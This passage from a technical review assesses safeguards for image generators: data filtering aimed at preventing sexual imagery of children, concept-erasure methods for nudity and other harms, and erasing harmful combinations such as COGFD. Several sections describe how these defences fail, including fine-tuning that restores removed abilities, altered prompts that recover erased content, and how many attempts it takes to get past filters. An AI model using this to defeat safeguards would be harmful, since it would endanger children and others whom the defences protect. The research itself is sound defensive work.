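Further training on pictures of children removed nearly all the protection. The retrained CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the model trained on unfiltered data, and the retrained LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. People in the retrained models' pictures still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures. Filtering also made no significant difference once the researchers adapted a model to depict one particular child. The risk applies to hosted models as well as open-weight ones, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model.

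A better detector would not solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared after the developers had trained the model and so could not have been in its training data. None of their prompts produced the character, even those that described its appearance in detail. After they retrained the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 out of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

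*Opt-In Art* (2024) found something similar with painting. The researchers trained a generator only on photographs, then gave it a few examples of an artist's work. In user studies, the generator's imitations were as good as those of models trained on huge collections that included art.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection and closed ones limited protection. The Sprigatito test is more encouraging than that for hosted services, because the unaltered model never drew the character. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Pristine Models*, where they trained generators on only the 131 dog-related categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When they asked these generators for the other 869 categories, a classifier recognised the requested category in at most 2% of the pictures, compared with 56% to 67%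 for models trained on all the categories.

Removing every image of a concept from the training data can stop a model from drawing it on request, at least when the concept is distinctive. This is harder with children than with garbage trucks or Pokémon, because a model trained on images of adults has already learned most of the features needed to draw a child.

### Effects on harmless pictures

A filter that removed every image of children from the training data would leave a generator unable to illustrate a children's book or a leaflet about vaccination. Creţu and colleagues treat this loss as the purpose of the filter and measure how filtering affects related concepts, which a developer would want to keep.

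They prompted each model for a "mother", a "woman" and a "playground". Filtering did not make mothers harder to generate, and on CC3M it made them easier, perhaps because pictures of mothers without children are simpler to learn from. But the generated mothers looked about 12 years older on CC3M and 9 years older on LAION-Face. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew mothers and women more often as paintings or other stylised images.

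Playgrounds became much harder to generate for models trained on LAION-Face but not significantly harder for those trained on CC3M. This is probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter removed most of those pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, and enough playground pictures remained.

A more selective detector changed these effects without removing them. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older. On CC3M, playgrounds became harder to generate, which had not happened with the less selective filter. Some of the changes may be due to the smaller amount of training data. The researchers did not test this by training a model on data with the same number of pictures removed at random.

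On a standard measure of overall image quality, the filtered LAION-Face model showed no significant difference on any of four test sets, even though it had trouble generating playgrounds. A developer who removes an ingredient should therefore measure concept retention for each thing that often appears beside it.

### How far the child-filtering results apply

The most obvious limitation is the use of glasses as a stand-in for sexual content. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while sexual imagery involves the whole body, so combining a child with sexual content may be harder than these results suggest. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability could differ between the two cases.

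Better evidence will be difficult to get. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that US law prohibits intentionally generating abuse imagery, even to test a model's safety, so developers either use stand-ins or avoid testing. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, want governments to let vetted institutions test models securely. They say it is still unclear how much data cleaning is enough and whether a model can learn two concepts without being able to combine them.

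In their own experiment, they used another harmless pair, training small generators on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then draw blonde people wearing glasses without having seen any. This worked only above a certain amount of training data, much as Okawa and colleagues found with coloured shapes. Nobody knows that threshold for pictures of children in a commercial generator.

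The effect of scale is also uncertain. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well for commercial models, because the same detector would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. As evidence, they note that the model trained on LAION-Face, the larger dataset, needed 9 attempts rather than 12. But the detector also missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face, and pictures of children made up over three times as large a share of the filtered data. Either difference could explain the drop. The researchers also trained only one filtered model for each combination of dataset and detector, and random variation between training runs can be large.

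They tested training-data filtering alone, although a hosted service would normally add content filters. Suppose a content filter blocks 95% of the harmful pictures a model produces. If the model produces a harmful picture on 90% of attempts, someone would need 66 attempts to be 95% sure of getting one past the filter. If removing an ingredient from the training data cuts that rate to 22%, they would need 271. This assumes that the two defences fail independently, which may be too generous. Still, 271 attempts give a company many more chances to notice the user and close the account.

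### Why filtering lasted longer in language models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about text. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect safely with questions about related but fairly harmless facts. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage, and the models showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

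The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while defences applied after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either. But in the image generators that Friedrich and colleagues trained, harmless fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of ordinary safety filtering.

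The results differ partly because O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other defences, while Creţu and colleagues compare it with no filter. The protection in *Deep Ignorance* is also modest in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse it would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

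Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that their dataset and test questions cost over $200,000 to create, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Ordinary pictures of children, by contrast, are easy to find.

Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment supports this explanation. They removed virus proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The filtered models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins changed little. But the missing sequences are mostly public, and retraining on them restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

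What a model has to relearn probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. Much of a child's appearance carries over from pictures of adults, and it isn't a set of separate facts. In the protein experiment, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus, the damage was mostly limited to those families, so similar proteins were a poor substitute for the missing ones.

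Results from language and protein models also seem to contradict the expectation that filtering weakens with scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models of different sizes and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computing power. Filtering still worked with imperfect labels if the models had enough training.

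In the protein experiment, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered ones improved too. On one test with viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Someone trying to make a harmful picture needs only a model that is good enough, so a growing gap would offer little protection if large filtered generators could still draw children convincingly. Creţu and colleagues tested only one size of generator, so their experiment can't settle this.

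### Choosing an ingredient

Ingredient filtering makes most sense when users can do without the ingredient, a detector can find nearly all of it, and nothing similar remains in the data. Few harmful combinations meet all three conditions, and users of a general-purpose generator could not do without most of the concepts in TwoHamsters. But a specialised tool, such as a generator for furniture or wallpaper designs, could leave out people altogether.

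To prevent a general-purpose generator from making sexual imagery of children, removing adult sexual material from the training data is probably better than removing images of children. Many services already forbid adult sexual images, so their users would lose little, and the same filter helps against sexual images of real adults made without their consent. The voluntary child-safety commitments that many developers have signed also call for keeping children and adult sexual content apart in training data. But sexual content is harder to define than childhood, and an ordinary safety filter cut nudity by only 40% in experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. Creţu and colleagues did not test removing adult sexual material, so it is unknown how many more attempts a user would need to produce the harmful images.

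Researchers have also begun looking for ways to use the data that a filter would discard. Rajan and colleagues train a generator on all the data but send the restricted concepts through a separate branch of the network, which the developer detaches before release. In one version of their dog experiment, the generator drew the permitted categories correctly 91% of the time, compared with 79% for a model trained only on permitted pictures, and neither drew the restricted ones. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether the excluded text can make a language model harder to retrain on the forbidden subject.

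Such methods suit ingredients that a developer may lawfully keep. They are much harder to apply to abuse imagery, which developers generally cannot possess or train on. Kale and colleagues therefore call for defences that resist harmful retraining without needing the harmful material. These include defences that would block training on children and sexual content together but allow training on either alone.

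## Erasing single concepts from a trained model

A developer with a finished generator can use concept erasure instead of paying to retrain it on filtered data. Researchers have mostly tested erasure on nudity, artists' styles and ordinary objects such as churches and parachutes. Much of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which appeared in 2022 and are well behind current generators.

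### How the main methods work

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, fine-tunes a model on its own predictions, so the developer needs no pictures of the unwanted concept. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original, with parameters $\theta^*$, and trains another copy, with parameters $\theta$. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the objective for a concept $c$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]\Big)\Big\rVert^2$$

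The square brackets contain the change in the original model's noise prediction when the prompt names the concept. ESD multiplies this change by a strength $\eta$ and subtracts it from the prediction made without a prompt. The new copy learns to output the result, so a request for nudity now pushes the picture away from nudity. The ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers, which ties the edit to particular words and suits artists' names. The ESD-u version trains the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *CRCE* (2025) points out that nothing in the objective protects other concepts.

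Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, needs no training run. It edits the matrices that turn token embeddings into the keys and values of cross-attention, and *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that it can edit several concepts together. Let $W_0$ be one of the original matrices, $c_i$ the embedding of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ the embedding of its replacement, and $c_j$ the embedding of a concept to keep. The new matrix $W$ minimises

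$$a\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+b\sum_j\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

With "naked" as the concept and "clothed" as its replacement, the first sum makes "naked" produce the keys and values that "clothed" used to produce. The second sum holds the listed concepts in place, and the last term limits the overall change. In its tests of UCE, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) set $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer in one step:

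$$W=W_0\Big(a\sum_i c_i^*c_i^T+b\sum_j c_jc_j^T+\lambda I\Big)\Big(a\sum_i c_ic_i^T+b\sum_j c_jc_j^T+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

The formula also explains why side effects occur. Suppose the developer erases one concept $c$ and lists nothing to keep. The output for any other embedding $d$ then changes by

$$\frac{a\,(c\cdot d)}{a\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W_0(c^*-c)$$

The change is proportional to $c\cdot d$, the overlap between the two embeddings. If "skin" or "bath" overlaps with "naked", the edit shifts those words too.

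Preference training gives the model examples of what to draw instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, had a language model write prompts for 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, then rewrite each prompt without the harmful concept. The generator they wanted to fix drew both versions, which gave them an unsafe image $x^U$ and a similar safe image $x^S$ for each unsafe prompt $p^U$. Let $\Delta(x,p)$ be the change in the model's noise-prediction error on image $x$ with prompt $p$, compared with the original model. The main loss is

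$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\Delta(x^S,p^U)-\Delta(x^U,p^U)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the safe image for the unsafe prompt and worse at predicting the unsafe image. A similar term uses the safe prompt, so the model keeps following ordinary requests. Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA (a small set of added weights) for each category, then merged the LoRAs.

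On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard reduced the share of inappropriate images from 51% to 7% on prompts like those used in training. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the model to produce a black image for unsafe prompts, the share was 21% and ordinary images got worse.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrained only the text encoder, using 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts. If $\tau$ is the original encoder and $\tau_s$ the new one, their objective is

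$$\min_{\tau_s}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\lVert\tau_s(P)-\tau(P)\rVert+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big|\cos\big(\tau_s(P),\tau(P)\big)\big|$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of safe prompts where they were, and the second rotates the embeddings of unsafe prompts until they are at right angles to the originals. Hu and colleagues chose to change the embeddings' direction because it affects harm more than their length does. In one test with changes of equal size, rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of nude body parts, while lengthening them removed 35.7%. On four sets of sexual prompts, SafeText removed about 99% of the nude body parts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Hu and colleagues used as their example of retraining on safe data, removed 64% to 78%, although its filter was loose.

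Steering acts while the picture forms, and Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, describe its two main kinds. Safe Latent Diffusion computes a direction for the user's prompt, $g_p=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$, and a direction $g_h$ in the same way from a list of harmful keywords. Its prediction is roughly

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+s\,(g_p-\mu\,g_h)$$

where $s$ sets how closely the picture follows the prompt and $\mu$ sets how strongly it avoids the harm. SAFREE works on the prompt's embedding $p$ instead. If $P_h$ is the projection onto the harmful part of the embedding space, SAFREE replaces $p$ with $(I-P_h)p$, which removes that part.

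### Erasure on transformer-based generators

Methods designed for the older U-Net models often transfer poorly to newer ones. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a version of ESD on FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer-based flow-matching model, but it had limited effect. They used I2P, a public test set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found 602 exposed body parts in the original model's images and 419 after ESD.

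Sun and colleagues' own method, published in August 2026, reduced the count to 66 while also erasing Van Gogh's style and ten kinds of object. They first made 12 copies of the model and erased one concept from each by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for images without the concept. They then trained a single LoRA to imitate all 12. At each step of drawing a picture, the LoRA learns to match the copy that has lost the concept in the prompt:

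$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\tfrac12\big\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,t)-\mu_{\phi_c}(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the next state of the picture according to the model in training, and $\mu_{\phi_c}$ is the next state according to the copy without concept $c$. For ordinary captions, the LoRA learns to match the unmodified FLUX.1 Schnell.

Erasing all 12 concepts in a single round of reinforcement learning still left 168 exposed body parts in the generated images and made ordinary pictures much worse. A copy with only nudity erased produced 53, slightly better than the combined model. The erased objects still appeared in 0.62% of the combined model's images on average, a strong result for a modern generator.

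Nudity was the hardest concept to remove without harming other concepts. When Sun and colleagues added the unmodified model as a teacher, the share of nudity that remained rose from 11% to about 33%. They attribute this to the many people in ordinary captions, since a model that relearns to draw people also regains some ability to draw them naked. Giving the hardest concepts more training brought the figure back to 11%.

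### Testing whether the concept stays away

An erasure may work only for the wording used to train it. With AlignGuard applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7% of images were inappropriate on prompts like those in its training set, compared with 11% on I2P and 16% on another set written by people. Deliberately altered prompts have recovered erased content from many edited models, though the most resistant models block nearly all the altered prompts that researchers have tried.

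*SPQR* found that harmless fine-tuning weakened several erasure methods, yet many comparisons test models only right after the edit. Sun and colleagues, for example, report no results after further training. Liu and colleagues recommend merging AlignGuard's LoRA into the model's weights before release so that users can't simply detach it. A developer who publishes weights should also fine-tune the edited model on ordinary pictures and measure the unsafe rate again.

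### What else an erasure damages

Most studies check for damage with FID and with CLIPScore, which measures how well each picture matches its prompt in CLIP's feature space. Sun and colleagues' object tests show that FID can be very misleading. With an earlier method called DVE, the erased object appeared in 3.8% of images, but the nine objects it should have kept appeared in only 19.4%. Its FID was still 23.7, far better than the unmodified model's 43.6. ESD was hardly selective, since the erased object still appeared in 54.8% of images and the other objects in 55.4%. Sun and colleagues' combined model erases all ten objects, so there is no equivalent figure for it, and the only evidence that it preserves other concepts is its FID and CLIPScore.

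In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether erasing a concept damages a model's ability to compose images. They used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested each on 200 prompts for nudity. To measure composition, they used two benchmarks of harmless prompts, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, which check whether a model gets colours, positions, numbers and combinations of objects right. They also took the nudity out of the 200 prompts, turning "a naked man" into "a man", and checked how well the pictures matched the new wording.

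| Method | Nudity prompts suppressed (%) | Change in T2I-CompBench++ score (%) | Two objects drawn correctly (%) | Change on rewritten prompts (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 35.1 | 0 | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4 | 32.3 | −2.9 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2 | 26.8 | −1.8 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −10.5 | 24.0 | −9.2 | 18.0 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | 34.3 | −14.7 | 18.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −36.6 | 19.9 | −64.5 | 18.5 |
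| SalUn | 100 | −48.2 | 3.5 | −74.4 | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | −83.7 | 0.3 | −92.7 | 73.1 |

EraseDiff damaged the model so badly that it could hardly draw anything, which is why it suppressed nudity perfectly. AdvUnlearn's damage is easier to miss. Its FID is close to the original model's, but it draws two objects correctly little more than half as often as the original.

Koma and colleagues conclude that stronger erasure consistently reduces compositional ability. The extreme cases fit this, but ACE suppressed 99.5% of nudity prompts with almost no loss on either benchmark. It instead damaged pictures of ordinary people, which are closer to the erased concept. Averages can also hide losses. UCE's score on T2I-CompBench++ rose slightly because it drew shapes better, but its score for object positions fell by 22% and it drew two objects correctly less often.

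Even without an edit, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws two objects correctly only about a third of the time, so the losses may differ in size in newer models. Results also vary between tests of the same method. Koma and colleagues found that a model edited with MACE, another erasure method, drew two objects correctly in 24.2% of images, while a later study measured 8.8%.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used TIFA, a benchmark that turns each prompt into questions, such as how many vases a picture should contain. A vision-language model answers them from the picture. With 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, TIFA can detect small errors that don't change the overall impression.

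DES, which retrains the text encoder, reduced nudity on I2P's sexual prompts from 34.3% to 1.2%, and its FID was better than the original model's. But its TIFA score fell from 76.3% to 71.6%, and its score on questions about food fell from 84.1% to 71.1%. With AdvUnlearn, the TIFA score fell to 63.1%. SafeCLIP worked well for Friedrich and colleagues, who trained their backbone with it from the start, but it scored only 60.1% when Yousaf and colleagues tested it in the finished Stable Diffusion 1.4.

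Yousaf and colleagues traced the loss to the embeddings of harmless prompts. For $B$ prompts with embeddings $z_i$ and average $\bar z$, they define the spread as

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

After DES, the spread of the prompt embeddings fell to 80% of its original value, and to 68% for food prompts. With the embeddings closer together, the backbone had less information to tell prompts apart. Which prompts were near each other also changed, so "three golden retrievers" might end up closer to a prompt about a cat than before.

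Their repair, SAGE, adds two penalties to DES. One applies when the spread falls below its original value, and the other preserves the relationships between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Preserving them can restore links to nudity, so the researchers add the embedding of "nudity" to each prompt before comparing it with its neighbours. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAGE scored 75.4% on TIFA, with nudity still at 1.2%. The spread penalty alone raised DES's score to 74.5%, which is better evidence for their explanation than the correlation between spread and score.

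The repair worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the TIFA score fell from 79.1% to 75.7%, about the same loss as with AlignGuard, and 6.0% of sexual prompts still produced nudity. SAGE also applies only to methods that retrain the text encoder, and the developer must name the concept to suppress.

### Erasing several harms together

A public generator needs protection against more than nudity. Zhang and colleagues, the group behind *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, tested nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4: three kinds of steering, three closed-form edits and three fine-tuning methods, including AlignGuard under its earlier name, SafetyDPO. They defended the model separately against explicit harms, copyright infringement and politically sensitive pictures. The closed-form edits show how much the share of prompts that still succeeded depends on the category:

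| Method | Violence (%) | Copyright (%) | Political (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| UCE | 37.5 | 54.5 | 23.9 |
| RECE | 20.0 | Model unusable | Model unusable |
| SPEED | 36.4 | 85.4 | 20.1 |

SPEED removed most political content without a loss in CLIPScore but did not remove copyrighted content. The researchers attribute this to the many unrelated visual forms that copyrighted characters and logos take, since erasure works best on things that look alike. Steering and closed-form edits were generally worse than fine-tuning at covering several explicit harms together. Among the fine-tuning methods, MACE gave some of the strongest protection, but its CLIPScore fell from 31.0 to 25.1. TRCE kept a score of 30.5 and was the most effective against pornography. No method was best in every category, so a developer may need different defences for different harms.

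Long lists of concepts also cause problems. ESD, UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion all failed when Liu and colleagues tried them with AlignGuard's 723 concepts, so the published comparison uses only the seven category names for these methods. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, ESD with keywords for seven categories only reduced the share of harmful images on I2P from 42.2% to 42.0%.

Xiang and colleagues also found that suppressing one harm can increase another. They used Safe Latent Diffusion to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from different categories and measured the share of harmful images:

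| Steering away from | Sexual prompts (%) | Violent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Hate was the only category where steering made anything worse than no steering, and only by about five percentage points. Dilution was a much larger problem. Steering away from sexual content alone left 3.2% of images from sexual prompts harmful, but steering away from all the categories at once left 48.8%. Safe Latent Diffusion combines all the keywords into one direction, and the directions for different harms partly cancel out.

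The proposed solution computes a separate direction $g_i$ for each harm at every step and uses only the one that best matches the direction of the prompt, measured by

$$\cos\theta_i=\frac{g_i\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

This method reduced the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% on one benchmark and from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P, with almost no change in FID. It requires an extra prediction for every category at every step. Having GPT-4o choose the category once, before generation, was less reliable. Xiang and colleagues think this is partly because some prompts were misclassified and partly because the most relevant harm can change as the picture forms.

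Training against one category of harm can reduce others instead of conflicting with them. In AlignGuard, each LoRA trained on a single category reduced harm in all seven. The one trained only on hate, for example, reduced the share of inappropriate images generated from sexual prompts from 54% to 11%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. Their training pairs also show the model a safe image to move towards, whereas methods that only steer away from a harm don't specify what to generate instead.

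### Harmful combinations have no single concept to erase

These methods suit nudity because a developer can name the concept and accept a model that can no longer depict it, but a developer would not accept a model that can't depict pigs or mosques. Liu and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with knives, which are harmless in a picture of a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment.

A developer could try giving UCE the whole phrase "a pig in a mosque" as the concept to erase. But the phrase's embeddings overlap heavily with those of "pig" and "mosque", so the edit would also shift those words. Listing both words as concepts to keep would counteract this, but the edit could then rely only on whatever small difference the text encoder makes between a pig in a mosque and a pig anywhere else.

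A high defence rate on TwoHamsters can also reflect damage to the model. An edit such as AdvUnlearn, which makes a model worse at drawing any two objects together, would tend to raise the rate.

Preference training comes closest to what is needed, because a pair of images can show an unacceptable arrangement beside an acceptable one. But AlignGuard makes those pairs from a list of harmful concepts, such as "homicide", and uses a language model to remove the listed concept from each prompt. This method doesn't cover a prompt for a pig in a mosque, which contains no harmful word to remove.

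## Erasing a combination while keeping its parts

A method for erasing harmful combinations already existed when Zhang and colleagues called for logic-oriented alignment. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced COGFD, which fine-tunes a generator to stop drawing two or more concepts together while still drawing each one separately. It remains the closest existing test of the idea. They designed it to handle the many ways people can describe the same harmful scene, which make erasing one phrase insufficient, and to limit the damage that forgetting a combination tends to do to a model's ability to draw the individual concepts.

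### How COGFD works

COGFD first builds a list of combinations with the same harmful meaning, then fine-tunes the model on that list. For the theme of underage drinking, the steps are:

1. The developer supplies a starting phrase, "kids drink wine".
2. A language model called the Generator splits the phrase into its parts (kid, drink, wine). It also writes an equivalent phrase, such as "children consume wine", and related ones, such as "minor imbibes wine".
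3. A second language model, the Reviewer, looks for mistakes and sends them back until it finds no more. In this example, the Generator had included "youth drinks beverage", which would cover a teenager with a glass of milk. After the review, the phrase became "youth drinks alcoholic beverages".
4. The program adds the results to a graph that records which phrases mean the same thing and which parts each contains. It then picks one of the new phrases and repeats the process.
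5. Fine-tuning draws combinations from the graph at random. It pushes the model away from its old output on each combination and holds it near its old output on each part.

Nie and colleagues used GPT-4 for both language models. The fine-tuning compares the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, with parameters $\theta^*$. For a prompt $p$, the distance between them is

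$$D(p)=\sum_{t\ \text{early}}\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,p)\big\rVert^2$$

This adds up the squared differences between their noise predictions over the early part of denoising, when the picture is still mostly noise. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, the loss is

$$L=\alpha\, e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\, e^{\,D(c_1)+\cdots+D(c_k)}$$

The first term shrinks as the model's predictions for "kids drink wine" move away from the original ones. The second term grows if the model's predictions for "kid", "drink" or "wine" change at all. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Nie and colleagues chose 0.1.

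This choice strongly favours preserving the parts. Before training, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Moving away from the combination can reduce the loss by at most 0.1. If the predictions for the parts drift by a total of more than about 0.105, the second term alone exceeds 1, so the loss is higher than before training.

The loss protects "kid" and "wine" as separate prompts, but not harmless images that pair either one with something else, such as a child drinking milk. Unlike preference training, it also doesn't specify what the model should draw when a prompt combines the two.

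### Why the early steps matter

A diffusion model sets the large shapes and their positions while the picture is still very noisy, and adds texture and detail later. A child and a wine glass already have their places in the scene before the details form, so an edit meant to keep them from appearing together has to change the early predictions.

Nie and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different ranges of its 1,000 noise levels, where 1,000 is pure noise. They measured the results with CLIPScore, which is higher when a picture matches its prompt.

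| Noise levels used in fine-tuning | CLIPScore, combination | CLIPScore, separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 750–1,000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990–1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |

Fine-tuning on the noisiest quarter of the denoising steps lowered the combination's score by nearly 11 points, and using only the noisiest 1% worked almost as well. The parts' score fell by 1.1 to 1.7 points whichever range the researchers used, so focusing on the early steps made the edit far more effective with little extra harm to the parts.

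These scores come from combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in the style of a sketch, not from harmful combinations. An object and a style may be easier to separate than two objects in the same scene. A lower CLIPScore also shows only that the picture matches the prompt less well, so it could be a good picture of something safer or just a bad picture.

The graph also matters. Without the links from each combination to its parts, the score for the parts fell to 25.02, because the fine-tuning no longer had information about which concepts to protect. Without the equivalent phrases, the combination's score fell only to 27.72.

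### Nie and colleagues' tests

Nie and colleagues tested COGFD on harmful combinations by building HarmfulCmb, a dataset of ten themes with 100 phrases each. Five themes pair minors with drinking, smoking, driving, weapons or factory work. The others include drink-driving, smoking during pregnancy, and Muslims with pork. ChatGPT wrote the phrases, and the researchers kept the ones that led Stable Diffusion to draw the intended scene.

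COGFD and five other erasure methods were each given one phrase per theme, such as "child drinking wine". Each resulting model then generated five pictures for each of the theme's other 99 phrases, 495 in all, and people counted those that still showed the theme. COGFD produced the fewest harmful pictures for all ten themes.

This is good evidence that erasing one phrase doesn't reliably erase equivalent phrases. It is weaker evidence for COGFD's loss function, because COGFD expanded the phrase into a graph while the other methods had only the original wording. Giving ESD or UCE the phrases from that graph would show how much of the advantage comes from the graph. The published chart has no bar for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much harm COGFD prevented.

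A separate experiment tested whether the model could still generate the parts in other combinations, which matters to ordinary users. The researchers erased 100 object-style pairs, one at a time, and continued each edit until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the erased pair. They then prompted the model for the same object in other styles and for other objects in the same style.

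| Method | Object recognised in other styles (%) | Style recognised with other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| CA | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

COGFD preserved both parts best. SalUn and FMN each kept one part much better than the other, which suggests that they erased the pair mainly by erasing one of its parts. However, the stopping rule required the model to show neither the object nor the style when asked for the pair, although losing either one would have been enough to break up the pair. Someone who asked for a sketch of a cat would get neither a cat nor a sketch, which is a poor result if the request was harmless.

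COGFD had little effect on ordinary pictures. On 30,000 everyday captions, FID rose from 14.55 to 14.91 and CLIPScore fell from 30.90 to 30.74, smaller changes than with ESD or UCE. These averages can hide narrower damage, as the tests of single-concept erasure showed.

### The TwoHamsters erasure test

Zhang and colleagues independently tested COGFD on SDXL, a newer and larger model than the one Nie and colleagues used. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they applied nine defences to four pairs from TwoHamsters. COGFD raised the defence rate from 0.41% to 74.18% on one pair, but only from 11.00% to 14.43% on another. UCE reached 66.32% on the second pair, so that pair could be suppressed in SDXL.

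Their results for COGFD don't support their conclusion that erasing harmful combinations leads to "utility collapse", meaning that the model loses too much of its ability to draw harmless things. On the pair where COGFD worked, concept retention for the parts fell only from 99.18% to 95.70%. The more serious problem was that it hardly worked on the other pair.

The revised paper averages results over ten pairs, chosen because they have the most prompts:

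| Defence on SDXL | Defence rate (%) | Both concepts drawn, harmful prompts (%) | Both concepts drawn, safe prompts (%) | Concept retention, SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.75 | 81.28 | 89.80 | 95.93 |
| KSCU | 44.62 | 61.00 | 88.24 | 91.32 |
| ESD | 39.87 | 66.85 | 88.60 | 93.31 |
| UCE | 38.60 | 65.67 | 89.06 | 93.07 |
| COGFD | 37.57 | 69.64 | 89.62 | 95.44 |
| SPEED | 37.57 | 69.51 | 89.14 | 93.16 |
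| Negative prompt | 34.12 | 71.44 | 83.60 | 94.47 |
| RECE | 32.36 | 71.53 | 80.58 | 86.48 |
| System prompt | 26.60 | 78.61 | 91.60 | 96.49 |
| Prompt Slider | 24.38 | 79.70 | 89.20 | 95.85 |

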